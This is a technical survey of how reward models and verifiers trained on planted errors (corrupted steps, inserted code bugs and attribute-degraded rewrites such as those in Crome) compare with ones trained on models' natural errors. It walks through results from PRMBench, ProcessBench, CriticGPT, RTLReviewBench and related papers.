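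Training on planted errors improved the accuracy of final answers only a little. Accuracy rose by less than 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 but did not improve for Gemma 3.

The drop is largest on Sudoku, but there was no coverage check, so it could come from planting the wrong kinds of error. Gemma 3's result on multiplication is better evidence, because the planted errors included 99% of its twin's mistakes and Gemma 3 still missed four out of five.

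### Why matching the errors was not enough

Wu and colleagues think the problem is that natural errors depend on context. A model makes a particular mistake at a particular step because of what it has written so far, whereas the program chose at random which steps to corrupt.

Even perfect coverage can fail for this reason. Suppose a model checks each step by recomputing it and comparing the results. It computes 95% of steps correctly, and on each of the other 5% it gets the same wrong answer every time. A fifth of the errors the program plants on those difficult steps happen to match the model's own wrong answer.

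Recomputing a step misses a planted error only when the planted answer equals the model's own wrong answer, which happens in 5% × 20% = 1% of cases, so the model recognizes 99% of planted errors. But it recognizes none of its natural errors, because they all fall on steps it computes wrongly, where a second attempt gives the same wrong answer. More training on planted errors won't help much, because recomputing already catches nearly all of them.

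The results partly fit this explanation. When a model writes that its answer was wrong and then immediately repeats the mistake, it still seems to be computing the wrong answer. The program matched Qwen2.5's mistakes more often than Gemma 3's, and Qwen2.5 also did better on natural errors, though it was already good at multiplication.

Other results don't fit so well. Wu and colleagues tried more complex ways of choosing where to plant errors, but these did not help. They chose Sudoku because checking a move is much easier than finding one. A model can spot a repeated number in a row without solving the puzzle, yet Qwen2.5 recognized only 8% of natural errors in Sudoku.

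They conclude that a model has to train on its own mistakes and suggest that this is why reinforcement learning teaches self-correction so well. They did not train a model with reinforcement learning for comparison.

### Scoring is a different task

These models learned to correct themselves, whereas a reward model only has to give the wrong solution a lower score. That is easier in some respects, because it doesn't require interrupting a solution or finding the right step. In the main test, the admission of a mistake counted only if it was the model's most likely next step. A model that gave it a 10% chance after wrong steps and 1% after correct ones would fail this test, but those probabilities would still rank solutions fairly well.

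A reward model may also score solutions from a generator whose mistakes differ from its own. If the explanation above is right, the reward model should miss errors most often when it and the generator start from the same model.

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, tested planted errors on a step-level reward model, which scores each step of a solution separately. They used a symbolic prover to generate correct chains of logical reasoning, then replaced one conclusion in each with a false one. The prover checked that the false conclusion did not follow from the earlier steps and recomputed the later steps as if that conclusion were true. This avoids the kind of contradiction that revealed the planted error in the sunlight example. Chi and Wang then wrote both chains in ordinary language, using the same names and background facts.

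The reward model was tested on natural errors from *ProcessBench*, a benchmark of mathematics solutions by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024). Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.1 out of 100 before training, 10.0 after training on 5,000 planted examples, and 19.2 after training on 20,000. A 7-billion-parameter model that Zheng and colleagues trained on human-labeled steps scored 56.5.

The low score isn't necessarily due to planting, since the training problems were about logic and the test problems about mathematics. On logic benchmarks, Chi and Wang had the reward model choose among eight solutions written by the untrained model. Its choices scored 59.1% on average, compared with 52.8% when the untrained model chose and 57.5% for the best reward model trained on other step-level data. So training on planted errors helped modestly with natural errors in the same field.

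### Corrupted numbers and symbols as negatives

The reward in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a more favorable result, but it was trained on natural errors as well. The method starts with human-written solutions to GSM8K problems and a language model's attempts at the same problems. The simplest version treats every human solution as good and every model solution as bad. This version has the two-author problem again, because the reward can succeed by recognizing whether a human or the model wrote a solution.

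The paper makes two changes. The first, answer agreement, moves a model's solution to the good side if its final answer matches the human's. This leaves only solutions with a different answer on the bad side, most of them with natural errors. The second adds human solutions to the bad side after a program corrupts them by flipping plus and minus signs, changing numbers slightly, or swapping the final answer with an earlier number.

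Answer agreement adds model-written text to the good side, and the corruptions add human-written text to the bad side, so whether the style is human or model-like predicts the label less well than before.

An experiment with Qwen2.5-3B introduced the changes one at a time. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a random correct solution scores higher than a random incorrect one. The next column shows the gain in accuracy from using the reward to choose among several sampled solutions instead of choosing at random. Calibration error measures how far the reward's confidence is from its accuracy.

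| Training data | AUROC | Gain from choosing | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human against model solutions | 62% | 4 points | 8% |
| With answer agreement | 77% | 8 points | 22% |
| Plus changed numbers | 78% | 10 points | 34% |
| Plus swapped numbers | 84% | 15 points | 27% |
| Plus changed symbols | 85% | 18 points | 31% |

Answer agreement added 15 points of AUROC, and all the corruptions together added 8. Answer agreement also raised the reward's correlation with correctness by 0.29, and the corruptions raised it by a further 0.07. But when the reward was used to choose a solution, the corruptions added more, 10 points compared with 4 for answer agreement.

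The reward's correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11, but the corruptions may not have caused the whole drop, because the paper doesn't make clear whether the 0.28 was measured before or after answer agreement.

The reward ranked solutions better, but its calibration got worse. The experiment covers only one model and one dataset. It never used corruptions without answer agreement, so it can't show whether planted errors alone would have worked.

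A further test measured how well the reward could locate an error. The best version came within seven tokens 86.1% of the time, about 30 points above chance. But the researchers planted these errors by changing operators and numbers, much as they had for training, so the test doesn't show that the reward can reliably locate natural errors. For those, the paper gives only individual examples.

### Making the generator go wrong

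In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) control where an error starts without deciding what it will be. They take a correct solution, keep the steps up to a random point and have the same generator rewrite the rest at a higher sampling temperature, repeating this until the final answer is wrong. The original solution becomes the chosen response and the new one the rejected response.

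Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. If token i has a raw score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose the correct next token scores 3 points higher than a plausible wrong one, and 17 points higher than each of 50,000 nonsensical ones.

| Temperature | Correct | Plausible but wrong | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 95.1% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
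| 1.1 | 93.0% | 6.1% | 0.9% |
| 1.4 | 72.3% | 8.5% | 19.2% |

In this example, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.4 less than doubles the chance of a plausible mistake but makes nonsense almost 100 times as likely. Lu and colleagues also found that a constantly high temperature produced garbled text, so they started at 1.1 and raised the temperature by 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4. This made garbled text rarer but did not eliminate it.

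The resulting errors fall between planted and natural. The generator makes them while trying to solve the problem, so they should include mistakes it is prone to make. But the higher temperature also produces mistakes it would rarely make at lower temperatures, and it can leave odd wording in the rejected solution as a construction artifact. Lu and colleagues report no response-only test.

The label depends on the final answer, so the chosen solution may still contain faulty reasoning. Lu and colleagues checked 87 of their correct solutions and found errors in only 2 of 369 steps. The error in the rejected solution comes after the branching point, though not necessarily in the first new step.

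This doesn't hold for harder problems. Zheng and colleagues found faulty steps in 3.5% of GSM8K solutions with correct final answers, compared with 18.8% for MATH and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The MATH figure suggests that some chosen responses in the pairs EvalPlanner and J1 labeled by final answer may also contain faulty steps.

Lu and colleagues trained the solver itself with DPO. They compared two training sets of about the same size: one with only ordinary pairs, in which the rejected solution was a normal sample with a wrong answer, and one that mixed ordinary and step-controlled pairs.

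| Model | GSM8K, ordinary pairs | GSM8K, mixture | MATH, ordinary pairs | MATH, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trained by Lu and colleagues | 79.0 | 80.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 81.4 | 81.7 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 78.3 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | 88.2 | 88.5 | 57.5 | 58.1 |

The mixture scores higher in every comparison, but two of the four models gain well under one point. MathCoder's gain of about 2 points is partly due to a weak baseline. With a smaller set of ordinary pairs, MathCoder had scored 79.2 on GSM8K and 42.9 on MATH, and the mixture improves on those scores by only 1.2 and 0.4 points.

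Step-controlled pairs differ from ordinary ones because they share their opening steps and use a higher temperature. Rewriting from the same point at normal temperature would separate the two effects. If the benefit comes from the shared opening, developers could get it with purely natural errors, but they would have to sample more solutions before one goes wrong.

### PRMBench against ProcessBench

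PRMBench (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for step-level reward models, contains mostly planted errors. GPT-4o made these by rewriting correct solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people had labeled the steps of model-written solutions. Volunteers checked a tenth of the rewritten solutions and approved over 92% of the changes in them.

Errors written by a language model can be easy to spot. Wu and colleagues had a model write errors in early experiments and found that the output often labeled the mistake as one or contained an implausible mistake. PRMBench also counts redundant steps as errors, even though such steps can be correct.

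ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions from 12 Qwen and Llama models, with no planted errors. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution or labeled it correct. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts agreed, which removed about 30% of the solutions and probably many of the most debatable errors.

The table compares eight reward models that score steps without writing out an analysis first. The scores come from the two benchmark papers and *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026).

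| Reward model | PRMBench (planted) | Rank | ProcessBench (natural) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 1 | 42.1 | 2 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 61.1 | 2 | 36.4 | 5 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 3 | 41.0 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 58.3 | 4 | 56.5 | 1 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 54.4 | 5 | 28.4 | 7 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 54.2 | 6 | 26.6 | 8 |
| Llemma-PRM800K-7B | 52.0 | 7 | 38.4 | 4 |
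| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.0 | 8 | 31.5 | 6 |

The rankings agree only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. A correlation this size could be chance with only eight models. The redundant steps don't explain the disagreement, because PRMBench's scores for false or contradictory steps alone rank the models in essentially the same order as its overall scores do.

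The two models trained on PRM800K, whose errors are natural, each rank three places higher on ProcessBench than on PRMBench. This suggests that training on natural errors helps more with natural errors than with planted ones, though two models are not much evidence.

The PRMBench and ProcessBench rankings agree much more closely when the comparison includes six newer versions of reward models that write an analysis before giving a verdict. The rank correlation across all 14 models is 0.90. The six score 65 to 75 on PRMBench's planted errors and 65 to 76 on ProcessBench's natural errors. They lead on ProcessBench and, with one narrow exception, on PRMBench. PRMBench can therefore separate strong reward models from weak ones, but it is less useful for choosing between similar ones.

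A high PRMBench score also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will choose better between whole solutions. Song and colleagues had seven reward models each pick one of eight solutions to each mathematics problem. Math-Shepherd-7B had the lowest PRMBench score but picked correct answers second most often, and the two measures were essentially unrelated across the seven models. However, the models were all within 2.4 points of each other at picking correct answers, so there was little difference for PRMBench scores to predict.

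### A reward model trained first on planted errors

Zhang and colleagues made three of the six newer versions, training them first on planted errors. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, inserted mistakes into correct solutions and wrote analyses of the steps. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to imitate these analyses. It then scored 72.9 on PRMBench and 72.3 on ProcessBench. A second stage of training, on natural errors labeled by humans, added only 1.0 and 2.0 points, respectively.

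A reward model trained on planted errors can do well on natural ones, and Zhang and colleagues' model scored far above Chi and Wang's 19.2. But it also had the advantages of training on mathematics, a newer starting model and analyses from a much larger model. The main results don't include a score for the 4-billion-parameter model before training, so it's unclear how much the planted errors contributed.

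Their largest reward model, with 14 billion parameters, scored 74.6 on PRMBench, while o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, scored 68.8. On ProcessBench, o1-mini scored higher, with 87.9 to the reward model's 75.8. Training on planted errors may have helped more on PRMBench than on ProcessBench, although Song and colleagues tested o1-mini on only 394 of PRMBench's 6,216 problems.

The reward model judges each step using the whole solution, including later steps. Without those later steps, the 4-billion-parameter version lost 16.0 points on ProcessBench but only 1.3 on PRMBench. The natural errors in ProcessBench may be harder to recognize until a later step relies on them, while the planted errors in PRMBench often stand out immediately. But ProcessBench is also scored more strictly, since a model gets credit for a faulty solution only if it finds the exact first error. Other changes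 to the reward model, such as removing its check of each step's own logic, also lowered scores more on ProcessBench, though none had such an uneven effect.

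## Inserted bugs compared with bugs that models write

Code is good for comparing planted and natural errors because tests can often show whether a program is wrong, and public repositories preserve thousands of real bugs along with their fixes. The same drop that Wu and colleagues found in arithmetic and Sudoku had already appeared in code in 2022.

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) trained a classifier to detect variable misuse, where a programmer has written the wrong variable name. A program had inserted the training bugs at random into correct Python functions. The classifier was nearly perfect on new functions with bugs inserted the same way. On real bugs from GitHub, its precision (the share of its alarms that are right) fell by 7% and its recall (the share of bugs it finds) fell by 56%.

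He and colleagues collected only real bugs that a program could have inserted using the same rewriting rules, so the real and inserted bugs were of the same types. The mismatch was more likely in which variables people confuse and where. A detector lost about as much when a trained model selected the bugs to insert in its training data.

He and colleagues got better results by training in two phases, first on about 150,000 inserted bugs of each type and then on a few hundred real ones mixed with tens of thousands of correct functions. Leaving out either phase made the detectors worse.

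### CriticGPT: bugs inserted by people

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to read a question and an answer containing code, and comment on the problems it finds. OpenAI wanted it to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers, and paid people to insert bugs for the project.

Most of the training data came from a procedure they called tampering. A contractor took an answer that ChatGPT had written, mostly in Python, and did the following:

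1. Edit the code to insert a subtle bug.
2. Describe the bug as if they had caught it in a code review.
3. Run an existing critic on the edited code and check that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
4. Rank three model-written critiques and their own description from best to worst.

A reward model learned from these rankings, and CriticGPT then trained against it with PPO. The preference pairs consist of critiques, and the buggy code is part of the prompt. Inserting a bug lets the contractor check whether a critique mentions it, but doesn't by itself determine which critique is chosen and which is rejected. Contractors agreed with each other more often when they had a known bug to check for.

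The third step removes obvious bugs. If the critic catches a bug with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the bug passes with probability 1 − p³. That is 88% for a bug the critic catches 50% of the time, 27% for one it catches 90% of the time and 3% for one it catches 99% of the time. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce the rule, but McAleese and colleagues found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also updated the critic twice while collecting data, so contractors had to get their bugs past a better critic each time.

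The researchers trained classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code, to check that the bugs weren't trivial to detect. Small classifiers did poorly, and larger ones did steadily better. Like a response-only test, this check can't show whether a classifier detected signs of editing or the bugs themselves. On the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time, so they must have used something the classifier missed.

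### Results on inserted and natural bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested the critics on new inserted bugs and on "detected" bugs, which ChatGPT had made on its own and a rater had already noticed.

On inserted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. On detected bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%.

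The fall from over 80% to 63% doesn't measure how well the training transferred, because the human critiques of detected bugs were more complete. A person had already caught every one of these bugs, so they tend to be easy for people.

The full CriticGPT system picks the best of 28 candidate critiques. Without that step, its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on detected ones, and on detected bugs its critiques could be less complete than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues report that CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Part of the shortfall was due to CriticGPT's smaller training budget. When they trained a version of ChatGPT on a similar budget, CriticGPT beat it on detected bugs in both precision and recall.

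Training on inserted bugs helped with natural ones. In an automated evaluation by GPT-4, critics trained only on critiques of unedited code did much worse on both kinds of bug. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because contractors disagree more when there is no known bug, which makes their rankings noisier. If they are right, much of the benefit came from better labels, which inserted bugs could provide without closely resembling natural ones.

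A sample of bugs that people detected leaves out the natural errors they missed. To look for missed errors, McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless, most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique found a serious problem in 24% of cases. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they found a serious problem in only 6% of cases.

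In another experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two ChatGPT solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, as judged by a test suite. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference.

### What changes when people write the errors

The contractors who inserted bugs for CriticGPT knew what they had broken, so their bugs are more reliable than SeaPO's, where many of the model's edits apparently failed. However, ChatGPT's original answer may already have contained a bug, which can remain in the code alongside the inserted one.

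Human editing also reintroduces the two-author problem on a small scale. ChatGPT wrote most of the code and a person wrote the faulty part, so a critic could learn to look for lines that don't read like ChatGPT's. This would help it find the bug but not explain it, and contractors rated the explanation. A reward model that only had to score the code could rely on the difference in style alone.

People also insert different kinds of bugs from the ones ChatGPT writes. A contractor has to think of a bug and describe it, while ChatGPT's bugs might come from a wrong interpretation of the request or a mistake about how a library works. Checking an inserted bug against a critic makes it harder to find but no more like ChatGPT's own. The inserted bugs were more severe than the bugs detected in ChatGPT's output and harder for people to catch.

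McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted bugs are quite different from natural ones, and suggest training models to insert bugs instead. OpenAI has since developed a newer reviewer that can search the whole codebase and run code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for practical use.

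The newer reviewer found a larger share of the known bugs in human-written code than in code by Codex, OpenAI's coding system. The reviewer and Codex are the same underlying model, so the reviewer may overlook the kinds of mistake it makes itself. But an earlier reviewer had found the known bugs and people had confirmed them, and the ones in Codex's code may have been harder to find.

### RTLReviewBench: two kinds of bug in the same design

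Inserted and natural bugs are hard to compare when the surrounding code also changes. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) tested five models as code reviewers. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 score of 0.847 on 100 inserted bugs and 0.066 on 50 real pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase).

Kumar and colleagues point out that the real changes were also much larger, with a median of 117 lines compared with 5. Only two of the 102 changes under 50 lines are real, so they can't separate the effect of size from the effect of using real bugs. The labels may matter too, because for the real changes a program marked whatever lines the bug fix had altered as the location of the bug. On another benchmark of 50 real pull requests, where people had selected the comments a reviewer should make, the same model scored 0.364.

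Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, controls for more of these differences. The benchmark consists of hardware designs in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. A model reads a specification and one module (a unit of the design) and says whether the module is correct, without running it. For 42 of the designs, there are two buggy modules:

- a real bug, in a module that Qwen2.5-Coder wrote and that failed the tests;
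- a mutation, made by changing a single operation in the correct module, for example by flipping a comparison.

Twelve models reviewed all of these modules, which makes 504 verdicts of each kind.

| | Real bugs | Mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy modules accepted as correct | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Correct modules rejected as buggy | 22.0% | 20.6% |

The models missed real bugs about three times as often as mutations, and ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than mutations. One weak model, Llama 3.3 70B, accounts for 9 of the 28 missed real bugs and 4 of the 9 missed mutations. Without it, the relative gap is slightly wider, with 4.1% of real bugs missed compared with 1.1% of mutations.

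Mahmud reports a p-value below 0.001 for the pooled difference. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because all twelve models reviewed the same 42 real bugs, so a few difficult ones could account for many of the misses.

Mahmud suggests that mutations are easier to spot because they change one visible token, while a language model's bug sits in code written to look right. The correct modules are public and may be in the models' training data, as Mahmud notes, so a mutation could also stand out because it differs from code the model remembers. Qwen wrote its modules from scratch, so there is no original to compare them with.

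Some mutations are harder to catch than others. In the full set of 50 mutated designs, the models missed 6 of the 120 mutations (5%) that swapped the two outcomes of a conditional expression, which is close to their miss rate for real bugs. They missed none of the 132 that swapped logical operators.

The rate at which models rejected correct code hardly changed, as expected, since the correct modules were identical in both comparisons. These false alarms were far more common than missed bugs. On the main set of 114 designs, GPT-4.1 missed 2% of the bugs but rejected 59% of the correct modules. A reward model with these error rates would penalize most correct code but still score well on a test that uses only buggy modules.

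Natural errors also need checking. Six of the original 120 "bugs" were correct logic that failed because of quirks in the simulator. These six accounted for half of the bugs that models had supposedly missed, and Mahmud removed them from the main results.

RTLReviewBench shows that single-operator mutations make a judge look better than it is. It only tests existing judges, so it doesn't show how much a judge would learn from training on these mutations.

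### Sampled answers and broken tool calls

Developers can avoid the mismatch by inserting errors only where natural ones are hard to collect. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* when they trained FARE, a family of LLM judges from Salesforce. About 1.4 million of their 2.5 million training examples came from existing datasets, and they made the rest in two ways.

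For questions with a known answer, they sampled up to 20 responses from a pool of 12 models, graded each against the answer, and paired correct responses with incorrect ones. The errors are therefore mistakes the models made themselves. The two responses in a pair can come from different models, and stronger models are right more often, so knowing which model wrote a response still helps slightly in predicting its label.

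Tool calls are requests a model makes to another program. For these, they listed mistakes that models often make, such as missing arguments, values of the wrong type and malformed code, and used a rule-based program to insert them into correct calls. For example, the program might change "days = 3" to "days = three" in a call to a weather service.

The labels are very reliable because a call like this breaks the tool's rules. For the same reason, an ordinary program could catch most of these errors without a judge. A judge is needed to catch a call to the wrong tool, or a valid request for 3 days of weather when the user asked for 5, but Xu and colleagues don't list either among their planted errors.

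In their ablations, Xu and colleagues varied the share of examples with no written reasoning, the order of the examples and the handling of the model's hidden reasoning, but they did not separate the effects of sampled and planted errors.

The benchmark results don't settle the question either. On When2Call, the 8-billion-parameter judge's score rose from 59.7% to 80.3% and the 20-billion-parameter judge's from 61.3% to 76.7%. But this benchmark tests whether a model should call a tool at all, or should answer directly, ask a question or decline instead. The training set also included preference pairs from When2Call, which probably explain more of the gain than malformed calls do.

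The evidence for sampled errors is better. Xu and colleagues had judges choose among ten answers by Llama-3.1-8B to problems from MATH. On Zhou and colleagues' scale, where 0 means no gain and 1 means a perfect choice, the larger FARE judge scored 0.87, while the model it was trained from scored 0.18 with the same prompt. The answers contain natural errors, as did much of FARE's mathematics training data, including its pairs from MATH.

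### Bugs that a model makes by accident

Models now insert bugs too, as McAleese and colleagues had suggested. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) has language models change single lines of correct programs and keeps a change only if the program then fails its tests. This confirms that the change broke something, but the bugs are still deliberate.

*BugPilot* (2025) compares bugs that a coding agent was told to introduce into a repository with bugs that it introduced by accident while adding a requested feature. The deliberate bugs lacked variety and were usually far simpler than real ones. For all three models tested, the accidental bugs were harder to fix than the deliberate bugs and those from two earlier datasets.

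Being hard to fix doesn't make a bug natural, since CriticGPT's inserted bugs were also harder than natural ones. The stronger argument for accidental bugs is that the agent makes them while trying to add a feature to working code, which is how many real bugs arise.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) gets accidental bugs from failed repairs. One agent deliberately inserts a bug, and another tries to fix it. If the attempt fails, the resulting code, including the second agent's own mistakes, becomes a new bug to solve.

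The accidental bugs in these studies are natural errors, even though the developer sets up the task. Bugs that people insert can be just as subtle but tend to be of different kinds, and most single-operator mutations are easier to spot. However, *BugPilot* and the self-play method train agents to repair code, not judges to score it. None of these studies trains one judge on accidental bugs and another on deliberate ones, then tests both on natural errors.

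## Crome: one attribute degraded at a time, with ties on unrelated questions

Developers can try to keep construction artifacts out of the rejected responses, as Yang and colleagues did by matching their two prompts. They can also add training examples to teach the reward model to ignore them. Crome, a method from Google DeepMind and several universities, takes the second approach. Srivastava and colleagues use a language model to make one quality of an answer worse or better at a time. They then attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question, which neither answer helps with, and label each pair a tie.

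### Ten rewrites of each pair

Crome starts from about 60,000 pairs in UltraFeedback and expands each one as follows:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, reads the question and both responses and names five attributes that decide how good an answer is.
2. For each attribute, it lists five things in an answer that would raise or lower it.
3. It rewrites the chosen response five times, making one attribute much worse each time, and the rejected response five times, making one attribute much better each time.
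4. A language model checks each rewrite and passes it only if the intended attribute changed noticeably and nothing else did.

Crome then pairs each original with its rewrite. The original is the chosen response if the rewrite degrades it, and the rejected response if the rewrite improves it.

Srivastava and colleagues give one full example. The user asks for a table of two possible causes of global warming, and Gemini names accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness as the attributes. Its less accurate version claims that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter" and that cleared land warms the planet by becoming smoother. These errors are easy to catch, probably because the prompt asks for a significant change and has no severity levels like SeaPO's.

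The edits also change attributes they weren't meant to change. The less concise version adds filler, but it also explains that the gases absorb infrared radiation, which makes it more complete. The checker passed this version even though it adds a new error, that sunlight reflected off cleared land causes warming. The original answer mistakenly says that cleared land reflects less sunlight, when it usually reflects more than forest does. In the accuracy pair, this mistake is in the answer labeled as more accurate.

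According to a theorem in the preprint, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant attributes. But the theorem assumes that an edit leaves every irrelevant attribute unchanged, which excludes construction artifacts.

### The tie loss and the filter

The two answers in a tie can be an original preference pair or an answer and its rewrite. One tie in the paper pairs two summaries of the themes in *The Chances*, a 17th-century comedy by John Fletcher, with an unrelated question about how programming differs for RS232 and RS485, two serial communication standards.

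Preference pairs use the Bradley–Terry loss. If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

tie loss = −½ [ log σ(d) + log σ(−d) ].

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are 2 points apart. The full loss is

total loss = sum of preference losses + λ × sum of tie losses,

with λ set to 1. (The paper prints a minus sign before the tie term, which would reward score differences and must be a misprint.)

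Before training, Srivastava and colleagues filter the new examples with a reward model trained only on the original data. Let p be the probability this model gives to one response beating the other, and t the label: 1, 0, or 0.5 for a tie. An example stays if

|p − t| > 0.2.

A preference pair stays in the training set if the earlier model gives the chosen response less than an 80% chance of being better. A tie stays if the model gives either answer more than a 70% chance of being better. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

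The filter saves training time on easy examples, but it also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 5% of the new pairs are mislabeled, and the filter keeps 30% of the correctly labeled pairs and 90% of the mislabeled ones, since most of their labels contradict the earlier model's predictions. Then nearly 14% of the remaining pairs are mislabeled.

### How a tie counteracts a trace

In the two-feature example, a harmless phrase appeared in 60% of rejected responses and 5% of chosen ones, and cost an answer 3.35 points. Suppose every pair also appears as a tie under an unrelated question, and the reward model applies the same penalty w whatever the question is. The phrase is only in the rejected response in 57% of pairs, and only in the chosen one in 2%. The combined loss is

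−0.57 log σ(w) − 0.02 log σ(−w) − 0.59 × ½ [ log σ(w) + log σ(−w) ],

which is lowest at w = log(0.865 / 0.315), or about 1.0. The ties remove more than two thirds of the penalty, and nobody had to know what the phrase was. With one tie for every ten preference pairs, roughly Crome's ratio before filtering, the penalty would fall only to about 2.5.

Ties also shrink the penalty for real faults that are visible under any question. In the example, an error lowered the score by 3.15 points. If the reward model can spot the error without using the question, as with bad arithmetic, equal numbers of ties and preference pairs reduce that penalty to about 1.0 as well, and the phrase still narrowly outweighs the error. Ties change the balance only for faults that depend on the question, such as answering a different one. Clear writing, correct facts and sound logic are good under almost any question,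 so ties may reduce the reward for them as well as for the artifacts.

The ties don't train the reward model to ignore artifacts that depend on the question. Suppose degraded answers tend to repeat fewer of the question's words. When the question is replaced with an unrelated one, neither answer repeats many of its words, so the tie doesn't discourage the model from using word overlap to score answers.

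A large reward model can also minimize both losses while keeping the artifact, by applying the full 3.35-point penalty when an answer is relevant and scoring all irrelevant answers equally. Srivastava and colleagues write that ties teach a reward model to reward bullet points only when an answer's content is relevant. Nearly every answer is relevant in ordinary use, so a model that learned this would still overrate bullet points. Ties work only if dropping a cue everywhere is easier for a reward model to learn than dropping it only for irrelevant answers.

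### Earlier evidence from RRM

Ties on unrelated questions come from *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), Crome's main baseline. RRM makes 14 extra examples from a pair and four responses to two other prompts, without generating new text. In eight, a response to the prompt is preferred to one written for another prompt. The other six are ties between responses written for other prompts.

The RRM paper tested its method with a planted artifact, adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. Reward models then picked the best of 8 or 64 new responses, some of which had the same phrase added at random. The RRM model picked responses with the phrase less often than an ordinary reward model did.

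The ties may contribute little to the improvement. When Liu, Xiong and colleagues left them out, the language model trained with the resulting reward model had a win rate of 51.7% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat responses, down from 52.5% with the ties. Its score on MT-Bench rose slightly, from 8.31 to 8.44. With the ordinary reward model, the figures were 33.5% and 7.27, so nearly all of the improvement came from the comparisons with off-topic responses. These comparisons also work against artifacts, because a response borrowed from another prompt puts its stock phrases among the rejected responses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that this kind of comparison is effective.

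### Gemini's style as a cue

UltraFeedback dates from 2023, before Gemini 2.0 existed, so Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote none of the original responses. Every degraded or improved pair in Crome therefore has the two-author problem.

As in RMBoost, an equal mix of improved and degraded rewrites would stop Gemini's general style from predicting the label, though traces specific to degrading could still predict it. The filter could upset this balance if the earlier reward model scores Gemini's prose highly, because that model will then rank most of the improved pairs correctly and the filter will drop them. If Gemini's text were the rejected response in 70% of the remaining pairs, the penalty on its style that best fits the labels would be log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85 points. The papers give the total amount of data but not this split.

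Ties between an original and its rewrite discourage the reward model from relying on the authorship cue. But the filter keeps a tie only if the earlier model scores one answer much higher than the other, and that model has never trained on a rewrite. Its scores may not respond to a trace that first appears in Gemini's degraded answers, in which case the filter discards the ties that would have counteracted that trace. Running the filter again with a reward model trained on the rewrites would fix this.

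### Results on RewardBench

Srivastava and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, both as a Bradley–Terry reward model and as a pairwise one, which reads both responses and predicts which is better. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| Type | Training | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Original data | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
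| Pairwise | RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Pairwise | Crome | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| Bradley–Terry | Original data | 79.1 | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Bradley–Terry | RRM | 83.5 | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 |
| Bradley–Terry | Crome | 85.5 | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 |

The headline gains over RRM are 5.3 points on average, 12.4 on Safety and 7.1 on Reasoning, all from the pairwise model. (The first preprint's abstract gave 5.4, 13.2 and 7.2.) The Bradley–Terry model, the usual kind for reinforcement learning, gains only 2.0 points on average. With two other starting models, the average gain ranges from 1.1 to 5.5 points.

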